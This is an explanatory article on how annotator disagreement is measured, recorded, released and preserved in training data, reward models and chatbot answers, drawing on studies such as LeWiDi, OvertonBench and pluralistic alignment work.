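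Some apparent errors matched a dissenting annotator's label. The comments that the coder sorted included 19 insulting generalisations about women with a majority label of "not sexist". One of the three annotators had labelled 14 of them sexist. A score based on majority labels treats a prediction that matches this annotator's label the same as one that matches none of the three. Reporting errors separately for each vote split avoids this, and requires no new annotation if the team has kept the votes.

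Models trained on soft labels did better than those trained on majority labels in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), which used 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. At least three people judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Soft labels helped most on the tweets that annotators found hardest to agree on. Pastor and Oostdijk call these experiments preliminary. The results may differ from those on HateXplain partly because HateXplain is more than ten times larger, and vote counts add more information when a model has few examples to learn from.

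### Which annotators models predict badly

In the Learning with Disagreements competition, teams train models on the same datasets. Its third edition used four datasets and set two tasks, predicting the soft label for each item and predicting each annotator's answer (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Accurate predictions of individual answers can solve both tasks because they can be combined into a soft label, but knowing that 40% of five annotators said "toxic" doesn't show which two did.

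Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put labelled examples in a large language model's prompt and had it predict individual annotators' labels, rather than training a model for each annotator. The model predicted these labels effectively, and the soft labels they built from its predictions were competitive. They also got promising results by training a smaller model to predict the distribution of labels directly.

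Bazaid and Zubiaga had mixed results with a similar method. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra eight of an annotator's past labels and asked it to judge new comments as that person would. Compared with asking only whether the comment was sexist, this reduced errors in predicting individual labels for Saudi and Egyptian comments, but raised the error rate for Moroccan comments from 20.6% to 23.7%.

The annotators these methods are meant to help may be the hardest to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings and yes-or-no labels in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others on the same items and compared that with the error in predicting the annotator's remaining labels.

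Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range, or 250 on a 100-point scale. If the typical error for an average annotator is 25 points, or 625 when squared, it would be about 30 for someone who disagreed one standard deviation more. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. The number of items a person had labelled made no significant difference.

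A jury may therefore be least accurate about the members a platform most wants to hear from, and collecting more labels from them may not help much. However, the study doesn't separate people with a consistent minority view from people who click at random. Both groups disagree with other annotators, but no algorithm can predict random clicks. Showing annotators some items twice would help to tell the two groups apart.

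Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should work on guidelines that increase agreement. That is good advice only if the disagreement comes from unclear instructions rather than from knowledge the project wants to keep. In either case, a team should report prediction error separately for the annotators who dissent most often, and avoid using predicted votes for anyone whose votes the model can't predict.

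### Keeping disagreement when training a chatbot

The same choice of target arises in training chatbots. The largest reported effect of preserving disagreement comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five chatbot replies to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, including 5,475 for toxicity. The study covered 1,761 replies, each rated by an average of 3.1 people.

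Raters gave different ratings to 85.3% of the replies. This overstates the conflict, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. Three people choosing at random among five options would give identical ratings only 4% of the time.

Ali and colleagues found some demographic differences, which they report as percentages. They write that men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, for example, but the figure is a difference in odds. If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of men would. The analysis found these differences:

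- Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias.
- Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity.
- Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 58% higher odds for sensitivity.
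- People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness.

These seven significant results come from 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four. Several are too strong to be explained by chance, but the weaker ones need confirmation. Agreement within demographic groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants.

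The researchers then trained seven small open models with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model without a separate reward model, making the higher-rated of two replies more likely and the lower-rated one less likely. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Yet conservatives and Black participants had rated the replies as more emotionally aware. One possible explanation is that ratings change a model less when the raters are already satisfied with most replies.

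How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. The last column below is calculated from the study's totals because Ali and colleagues do not report the size of each training set.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity | Approximate number of ratings left |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| The average for each reply, rounded | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
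| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 | 260 |

Ali and colleagues point out that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority vote weakens alignment by suppressing minority views. The other rows suggest a different explanation. Averaging removes the disagreement about each reply just as majority vote does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Keeping one person's rating per reply preserves minority ratings in proportion to how common they are, but it worked slightly worse than majority vote.

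The two best methods both use everyone's rating. Majority vote often doesn't, because three people with five options may well give three different answers. If they choose 2, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, and the rule picks one at random. This would explain why majority vote did little better than using one rater. The average of 2, 4 and 5 is 3.67, which rounds to 4 and reflects all three ratings. The result for unanimous replies may be poor mainly because only about one in seven replies was unanimous.

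The same caution applies to the comparison of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, but the researchers made the two-point version by deleting all the neutral ratings, so it had less training data. A fairer test would give every method the same number of training pairs.

The study also relied on GPT-4o-mini to score the replies for toxicity. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time. A lower score therefore means that GPT-4o-mini rated the replies less toxic, and it doesn't show whose views the trained models reflected. To find out whether keeping every rating helps minorities, researchers would have to show the new replies to the people whose ratings majority vote had overruled. The results give a team good reason not to discard ratings, but they are weak evidence that preserving disagreement makes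 chatbots safer.

The training algorithm mattered too. On combined data for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, lowered it by only 0.020.

### One reward model for everyone

A reward model gives each reply the same score, no matter who is asking. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and 40% prefer B. The difference between the two scores represents the log odds of preferring A, so training moves it towards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores therefore record the split, but they would be the same whether everybody was mildly unsure or 60% felt strongly one way and 40% felt strongly the other.

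Most of the disagreement is lost in the next step, when reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Training usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original chatbot. If the original was equally likely to give either reply, the best policy gives A with odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. When β is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, which matches people's preferences. When β is 0.1, the odds are 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. In 2024 work cited by Ali and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where the chatbot disregards minority preferences, "preference collapse".

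Always giving A pleases 60% of people, so it isn't obviously wrong. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would please only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if the model always gives A, the same 40% of people get the reply they like less every time, and the reward model can't identify them.

A single score can also miss a good compromise. Suppose the 60% rank three replies A, C, B from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 to 40 in pairwise comparisons, so it gets the highest score, even though 40% of people rank it last and nobody ranks C last.

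One remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each group and choose replies by how well they serve the least satisfied group. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. In this example it would favour C over A or B. It needs annotator-level labels, and the groups have to reflect how people disagree. Ali and colleagues found alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups they studied, so a reward model for women or for conservatives would again average over people who want different things.

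## Recording how far annotators agreed

Choosing a training target and finding mistakes both depend on what a dataset records about each label. This information is easy to store while the project is running, but nobody can reconstruct it later from a majority label.

### A record for one post

In this invented record of the 3–2 post, two of the five places on the panel went to people who had moderated gaming forums.

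| Annotator | Place on the panel | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | Reserved | Toxic | The nickname in line two is a slur on gaming forums |
| A12 | Reserved | Toxic | Players use that nickname to insult a whole group |
| A19 | General | Not toxic | Friendly teasing |
| A23 | General | Not toxic | No swearing or threats |
| A31 | General | Not toxic | A joke about losing a game |

| Field | Entry |
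|---|---|
| Question | "Is this post toxic?", with version 3 of the guidelines |
| Working conditions | Annotators worked alone and saw no other answers or model suggestions |
| Responses | Five requested and five received; no blanks, no "can't tell", none removed |
| Distribution | 2 toxic, 3 not toxic |
| Single label | Not toxic |
| Rule behind the single label | Majority of the labels received; an extra annotator breaks ties |

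Both annotators who chose "toxic" cite the same nickname, which none of the other three mentions. Someone using the dataset could check whether it is a slur, which might resolve the disagreement.

Each annotator should keep the same code across the dataset, so that users can see whether A19, for example, often misses slurs. If annotators label the post again, the record should note what each had seen by then.

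The distribution should be recorded as counts, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many people labeled the item. If 2 of 5 randomly chosen people call a post toxic, the share in the population they came from could be from 5% to 85%. If 40 of 100 do, the range is about 30% to 50%.

Passages that an annotator left blank also need their own code. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analysed three research assistants' emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant labelled only 184 passages. When the blanks were counted as "no emotion", the F1 between this assistant's labels and a colleague's was 0.08, compared with 0.39 on the 184 passages alone. The blanks probably don't explain the whole difference, because the other two assistants also agreed more on those passages than on the whole book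 (0.49 against 0.38), so the passages were probably easier to label.

An explicit "can't tell" is a separate case. In GoEmotions, a public dataset of emotion labels, annotators could mark a text as very unclear. They used this option for 1.6% of labels overall, but one annotator used it about 12.6% of the time.

### What to record about the whole dataset

Some information applies to every item, such as how the team recruited, trained and paid annotators, how many items each person labelled, and which labels or people the team removed. Users also need the full guidelines, with the date of each revision.

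Research papers often leave out details that help explain why annotators agreed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from major language technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described any training for 18.7%. Without the guidelines and training details, a reader can't tell whether annotators agreed because the answers were clear or because the team had taught them what to say.

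These rates are approximate because a language model extracted them, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9% of the time on a test set. They may also be too favourable, since the search selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

### Choosing a measure of agreement

Agreement measures can give very different results for the same labels. Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both call 90 of them "not toxic" and 2 "toxic", and they disagree about the other 8, with each calling 4 of them toxic. They agree on 92% of posts, but Krippendorff's alpha is 0.29. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91. Alpha is low because the annotators agree on only 2 of the 10 posts that at least one of them calls toxic. A team building a toxicity detector should care more about this low agreement on toxic posts than about the 92%.

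The guide by James (2026), *Counting on Consensus*, compares measures by the type of label, the number of annotators and whether some labels are missing. The most relevant ones for annotation projects are these:

| Measure | Suitable for | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A simple description of categories | Can be high by chance when one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators choosing categories | Sensitive to rare labels |
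| Weighted kappa | Two annotators using an ordered scale | Depends on how heavily large gaps count |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more annotators, with the same number of labels per item | Sensitive to rare labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or scales, any number of annotators, missing labels | Depends on the chosen distance between labels |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Categories (AC1) or ordered scales (AC2) with rare labels | Less familiar to readers |
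| Intraclass correlation | Continuous ratings | Has several versions with different assumptions |

Krippendorff's alpha can be used when different people label different items, as they do in many projects. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between labels for the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed among the items at random.

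Because alpha averages over the dataset, it can't show which items annotators disagreed on. Suppose five annotators label 90 posts in each of two datasets, and half the labels in each dataset are "toxic". In the first, the annotators split 4–1 on every post. In the second, they are unanimous on 30 posts and split 3–2 on the other 60. In both datasets, 40% of the pairs of labels for the same post disagree, so alpha is 0.20.

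The two datasets differ in the spread of labels for each post. Entropy, a common measure of spread, is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for 4–1 and 0.97 for 3–2. James recommends reporting spread as well as an agreement coefficient. For a small panel, a count of the items with each split is easier to understand.

Neither figure shows why the annotators disagreed. Öhman and colleagues call low agreement or high entropy "an observation rather than a diagnosis". In the first dataset, the 90 dissenting labels might all come from one person, who has either misread the guidelines or noticed something the others missed. Or they might come from all five people, 18 each, which would look more like slips. Alpha and the spread of labels would be the same in both cases.

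James also advises reporting a confidence interval. For the second dataset, the 95% interval for alpha is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 if the posts are a random sample. This interval accounts for chance in which posts the team sampled but not for the choice of annotators. Five different people might have agreed far more or far less.

### When the same split means different things

A 3–2 vote can come from uncommon knowledge or from a misreading, and a distribution hides even more when annotators can choose several labels. Öhman and colleagues give three sets of answers that produce the same shares:

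| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share choosing fear | Share choosing anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, one person sees both emotions in the passage. In the second, anticipation is an alternative to the other emotion. If the blank in the third row counts as a "no", all three rows have the same shares, and a soft label would treat the passages as identical. Leaving the blank out raises the third row's shares to 100% and 50%.

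### Releasing individual labels

A team that stores all this may still publish only part of it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail. For the 3–2 post, the least detailed release would contain only "not toxic", and the next would give the percentage of annotators who chose "toxic" (40%). A third would list the five labels by annotator, and the fullest would add information about the annotators' backgrounds.

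To show what the first level leaves out, they measured how well each annotator's labels matched the majority's. In GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 for "disgust". In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators.

The sentiment result is weaker than it looks, because each person labelled only about 40 texts. If everyone's true kappa were 0.4 and the two labels were equally common, about a fifth of the annotators would score below 0.3 by chance. Chance explains much less of the GoEmotions result, where the average annotator supplied about 2,600 sets of labels. However, each annotator was compared with a majority that included their own vote, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

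White annotators agreed with the majority label for sentiment slightly more than Black annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.42 against 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics.

Low agreement with the majority can also come from careless labelling, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, or from differences in how readily annotators select labels. Öhman and colleagues compared GoEmotions annotators with others who had labelled the same texts. Excluding one extreme case, the annotators ranged from choosing about 0.24 fewer emotions per text than the others to 0.71 more. Someone who selects few labels may often leave out "disgust" when the majority chose it, even if they understand disgust the same way. The researchers could make this comparison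 only because the dataset has persistent annotator codes, which is a good argument for releasing them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset developers release individual labels, preferably anonymised, and let users decide how to combine them. They also ask developers to document how they recruited annotators and assigned items, and to provide demographic information when they can share it responsibly.

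### Forms that reveal little

CrowdWorkSheets, the documentation form that Díaz and colleagues designed, covers a dataset from the wording of the task to its maintenance after release. Four of its questions concern the analysis of labels. A team can answer all four and still tell readers almost nothing about disagreement, as these invented answers show:

| Question, in short | Uninformative answer | Useful answer |
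|---|---|---|
| How did you define and assess quality? | Annotators completed training and managers reviewed their work | Annotators gave the same label again on 91% of repeated posts; we did not treat dissent as an error |
| Did you analyse patterns of disagreement, and what did you find? | We discussed them at weekly meetings | 12% of posts split 3–2, mostly posts containing gaming slang |
| Did you look for the sources? | Yes, during feedback sessions | We read the reasons for 100 disputed posts: 38 depended on slang, 21 lacked context and 41 remain unexplained |
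| How do individual responses relate to the final labels? | We cleaned and processed the responses | The final label is the majority; the file also has every individual label, including the 310 we excluded |

The uninformative answers describe activities, while the useful ones give results that a reader can check against the data.

Many datasets omit basic facts about how they were annotated. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. It found no annotator demographics for 78 and no clear account of quality checks for 69. Only 7 reported annotators' experience with the subject, social media or online abuse. In Fazelpour and Fleisher's framework, such experience matters more than age or gender.

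To settle disagreements, 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators and 8 held meetings. Majority vote is reasonable when annotators are applying a fixed rule. Discarding the disputed items, as 9 datasets did, is harder to defend. Suppose 20% of annotators recognise a slur and call every post containing it toxic, while the rest see nothing wrong. With random panels of five, 67% of these posts will be disputed and discarded. The other 33% will have panels in which nobody recognises the slur, so they will stay in the dataset, unanimously labelled "not toxic". Agreement will be perfect, but practically every remaining post with the slur will have the wrong label.

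Requiring authors to complete a checklist may not be enough to improve reporting. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced one that includes questions about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was already improving before then, showed no clear jump that year and improved more slowly afterwards, though other changes in the field could have hidden the checklist's effect. Throughout the period, papers that used people to evaluate models reported less about those people than papers that created datasets did about their annotators, even though a paper's main claim may depend on those evaluations.

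### Connecting the people, the process and the labels

Fazelpour and Fleisher want documentation to show whether decisions at the three stages fit together. A level of consensus is hard to interpret without knowing who the annotators were and how they worked.

For example, suppose two panels of five label the same 100 posts as toxic or not toxic. Both panels unanimously call 45 of the posts toxic and another 45 not toxic. The other 10 contain a slur that nobody on the first panel knows, so that panel unanimously calls them not toxic. Two members of the second panel know the slur and call those posts toxic, but the other three do not. Alpha is 1 for the first panel and 0.88 for the second, so anyone choosing the dataset with the higher alpha would pick the one whose annotators did not know the slur.

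Low agreement doesn't show that a panel was diverse. The three assistants who labelled the Hemingway passages were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. The two who labelled most of the book still chose the same first emotion for only 42% of passages.

A record that connects the stages can also reveal decisions that undo one another. A team might reserve places on a panel for people who know the subject, then let the majority outvote them. It might ask for personal opinions but publish a single answer per item as correct, or let annotators discuss their labels but report their agreement as though they had worked alone. Each decision could look reasonable in its own section of a form. An auditor can look for these conflicts by tracing a few disputed items from the recruitment of the panel to the label in the published file, though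 Fazelpour and Fleisher don't provide a test of coherence.

### Protecting annotators

The details that make disagreement informative can also reveal who the annotators are, even without demographic information. Suppose 100 people label 1,000 posts, with five people assigned to each post at random, and the data lists each annotator's code beside the posts they labelled. If one of them tells a friend about two memorable posts, there is about an 85% chance that only one code appears beside both. The friend can then look up every label that person gave. Reserved places and written reasons make identification even easier.

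A team can reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Publish less to everyone.** The public file can contain vote counts and the rule behind the single label. Researchers can apply for the individual labels, stating who they are and what they plan to do, as in the invented case study that Díaz and colleagues use to illustrate their form.
- **Combine small categories.** After merging ages or countries, the team should check that several people share even the rarest combination of traits.
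- **Change the codes between batches.** This limits how much anyone can learn after identifying a person in one batch, but it also prevents users from following that person's labels across the dataset.
- **Edit the reasons.** A short list of the facts each reason relies on reveals less about the writer than the original wording does.
- **Collect less.** Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting standards should not push researchers to gather sensitive details they don't need.

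Annotators should know before they start what the team will publish and whether they can withdraw later. Withdrawal conflicts with complete anonymity. In the case study by Díaz and colleagues, the team keeps no link between people and their answers, so it can't remove anyone's labels on request. One compromise is to keep the link in a separate, secure file until an announced withdrawal deadline, then delete the link. The deadline should come before the release, because labels withdrawn afterwards would remain in copies that others have downloaded.

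### An audit list

Someone judging a dataset can start with these checks:

1. Look for individual labels with codes that stay the same across items. If there are only totals, nobody can tell one persistent dissenter from many occasional ones.
2. Check that "no", "can't tell" and a blank have different codes.
3. Find the rule behind each single label, and what the team removed before applying it.
4. See which agreement measure the team used, and whether it calculated the figure before or after filtering and discussion.
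5. Count the items at each kind of split.
6. Find out whether annotators saw other people's answers or a model's suggestion before their first label.
7. Ask what knowledge the task needs, and whether anyone with that knowledge labelled the relevant items.
8. Read the reasons for about 20 disputed items and 20 unanimous ones. If there are no reasons, ask a few people with relevant knowledge to label those items again.
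9. Try to identify an annotator from two items that the person is known to have labelled. If this works, restrict access to the individual labels.

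## Conveying disagreement in a model's answers

Careful records of disagreement help dataset builders, but most people see only a system's answers. Fazelpour and Fleisher want those answers to convey disagreement too, so that users can recognise contested issues and decide how confident to be.

### Four answers for one post

A moderation tool could report on the 3–2 post in several ways:

| Form | What the user sees | What the user can't tell |
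|---|---|---|
| Single label | "Not toxic" | That anyone disagreed |
| Score | "2 of 5 annotators called this post toxic" | Who they were and why they thought so |
| Statement | "People disagree about whether this post is toxic" | How many disagree, and why |
| Positions with reasons | "Three annotators read this as teasing about a lost game. Two who have moderated gaming forums said the nickname in line two is a slur there." | Whether the nickname really is a slur, though the user can now check |

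A new post has no labels to count, so the tool must predict what share of annotators would call it toxic. Its predictions are calibrated if, among posts where it predicts 40%, 40% of labels are "toxic", and likewise for other values. Calibrated predictions can still fail to show which posts are disputed. For example, if 20% of all labels are "toxic", a tool that predicts 20% for every post is perfectly calibrated.

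A general statement that people disagree is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the split is 99–1 or 3–2. If a chatbot adds it to every answer, users may stop noticing it.

### What a share of annotators means

A user who sees "40% toxic" may mistake the share of annotators who called the post toxic for the probability that it is toxic. When two of five annotators call a post toxic, that probability could be 20% if all five are equally reliable, or over 99% if those two recognise a slur that the other three miss.

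The share of annotators who called the post toxic also does not measure public opinion, because the project reserved two of the five places for people who had moderated gaming forums. If 5% of the platform's users have done so, and only they would call the post toxic, the share is 5% among users but 40% among the annotators.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that any claim to represent people's views must specify whose views they are. A correct overall share can hide errors about particular groups. In the survey's hypothetical example, there are two groups of equal size, and an option is favoured by 80% of one and 20% of the other. A model that swaps these figures is wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts 50% overall.

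### Even or proportional space

Fazelpour and Fleisher adopt a rule from earlier work by Fazelpour and De-Arteaga for how an answer that summarises several positions should divide its space. Competing views that are equally justified should get equal space. When there is a justified consensus, each view should get space in proportion to its support, because equal space would amplify outliers.

Entropy, the measure of spread used for votes, can also measure how evenly an answer divides its space. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of space for each view. With two views, it reaches its maximum of 1 when each gets half. Suppose 100 people split 90 to 10, and a chatbot has ten sentences to report what they think:

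| | Even presentation | Proportional presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences for the majority and minority | 5 and 5 | 9 and 1 |
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Suitable when | Both views are equally justified | The majority's view is better justified |
| Risk when misapplied | False balance | A buried minority insight |

Suppose the 100 people are pharmacists judging whether two drugs are safe to take together. Ninety rely on several large trials, and ten rely on a study that its journal has since retracted. An answer that gave each side five sentences would create false balance, because readers could easily conclude that half of all pharmacists see a danger. A proportional answer is better, and it should mention the retraction.

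An answer that gives each view space in proportion to the number of annotators who hold it can understate or omit the most important information for the user. If only ten of 100 annotators recognise a slur in a post and the other 90 read the post as friendly teasing, a ten-sentence answer would have nine sentences on the teasing and one on the slur. A shorter answer might not mention the slur at all.

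Both examples have the same 90/10 split, so a designer can't use the numbers to choose the rule. The choice depends on people's reasons, which the project must have collected or be able to find out. Presenting both views evenly would suit a question such as whether children should look after their elderly parents, if the 90% have no better arguments than the 10%.

Neither rule quite fits the slur, because the minority of annotators who mentioned it are better informed. An answer should open with what the nickname means and then say that most annotators didn't mention it. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't discuss this case separately, but they suggest that systems show the kinds of reasoning behind different views, which would alert the user to the slur.

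### Covering the reasonable views

Much recent research on chatbots pursues a related aim called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic answer covers all the reasonable views on a question. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished this from two other aims. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective on request, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. For the 3–2 post, an Overton-pluralistic answer would describe both readings. A steerable model could judge the post as a forum moderator would, and a distributional model matched to the five annotators would answer "toxic" 40% of the time.

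Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The second condition can let in a popular falsehood, so a designer who wants a model's answers to cover the reasonable views still has to guard against false balance on factual questions.

OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measures coverage by asking people whether an answer represents them. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and chose 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about subjects such as family, work and religion. They proceeded in four steps:

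1. Each participant wrote a short answer to three of the questions, so about 60 people answered each one.
2. Participants rated how well eight chatbots' replies represented their own perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten short answers by other people, and an algorithm grouped participants who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
4. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions.

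The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and 5% held a mixed position. A reply that covers only these two viewpoints scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, gives the same reply 0.66.

| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
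| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Viewpoints that at least one model covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| A reply that covers only the largest viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Seven of the eight models had lower weighted scores than a reply that satisfied only the largest group. On the political questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest unweighted score and DeepSeek V3 had the lowest. On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 ranked first and o4-mini ranked second to last.

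A score of 0.39 doesn't mean that models omit 61% of the serious positions on an issue, because the algorithm could count a single person as a viewpoint and the researchers did not check whether each viewpoint was reasonable. The algorithm found an average of 9.6 viewpoints per political question among about 60 people. On diversity programmes, one of the four viewpoints belonged to one participant, so representing that person earned as much unweighted credit as representing the largest group. An answer that gives six positions a sentence each may also leave everyone feeling only partly represented.

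Still, the groups reflected differences in opinion. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

Covering many views is also different from appearing neutral, since a bland answer may seem neutral because it leaves out every minority view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time.

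### Scores for newer models

To test newer models without recruiting more people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings from what each participant had written and how they had rated other replies to the same question. On the political questions, the predicted ratings gave scores of 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro.

These predictions are less reliable than the reported rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores suggests. The researchers calculated that figure by replacing the human ratings for one model at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models' predicted scores are compared with their human scores, the rank correlation is only 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human scores and first on predicted scores. On individual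 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for using the average of the person's other ratings.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) report a score of 0.44 for GPT-5.4 on political and other questions. They explicitly asked the model for several perspectives, adjusted the benchmark and used a different judge, so this score isn't comparable with the others. Newer models have since replaced all of the models scored, and a team choosing a model now would do better to run a small study with people who hold the views the team cares about than to rely on these scores.

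### Training a model to cover more views

Ordinary training seems to cause some shift towards coverage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that training a language model to be an assistant leads it to combine, in one longer answer, information that the original model would have spread over several answers.

Fu and colleagues trained small models for coverage directly. They began with a collection of social situations, each with at least five perspectives, and taught a model to list perspectives and then summarise them. They then trained it further with GRPO, using a reward with three parts:

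- **Coverage**, the share of the reference perspectives that the reply matched. Each perspective in the reply could match only one reference, so a vague sentence couldn't earn credit for several.
- **Uniqueness**, the share of the listed perspectives that differed from one another, which had a fifth of the weight of coverage.
- **Format**, a small bonus for keeping to the expected layout.

Without the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer as training went on, because the model could raise its coverage by adding more text.

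On the researchers' own test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 21.0 out of 100 before this training and 47.2 after it. When explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained model scored 27.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. But on the adjusted OvertonBench, the trained model scored 0.43 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44.

The trained model probably did better on the first test partly because that test used the same kind of data as its training. A language model wrote the reference perspectives, and people then reviewed them. Training gives no reward for a view that both the language model and the reviewers left out, so this method can't recover knowledge that the reference list lacks. A team could instead build the list from annotators' reasons, including those of people with relevant experience.

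### Mentioning both sides without showing the split

An answer can list considerations on both sides without showing how much people disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, to 12 models and 25 US physicians. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma ten times.

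Models mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, such as the patient's autonomy or the duty to avoid harm, with both sides counting equally. But in 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Models were no less consistent on the cases that split the physicians most.

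The 86% is not comparable with OvertonBench's 0.39 because a sentence about autonomy was enough for Chandak and colleagues, while OvertonBench requires people who hold a view to feel mostly represented. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar difference in generated book reviews, which covered the topics in human reviews much better than their perspectives.

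Consistent recommendations are not necessarily a fault. The study compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 people, and one physician might also give the same answer ten times. Patients may also want a clear recommendation. But they can get a second opinion from another doctor, while asking the same model again will usually produce the same advice. In a case that divides physicians, the model's answer could include its recommendation, a note that many doctors would choose the other option, and their main reason.

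### Agreeing with whoever is asking

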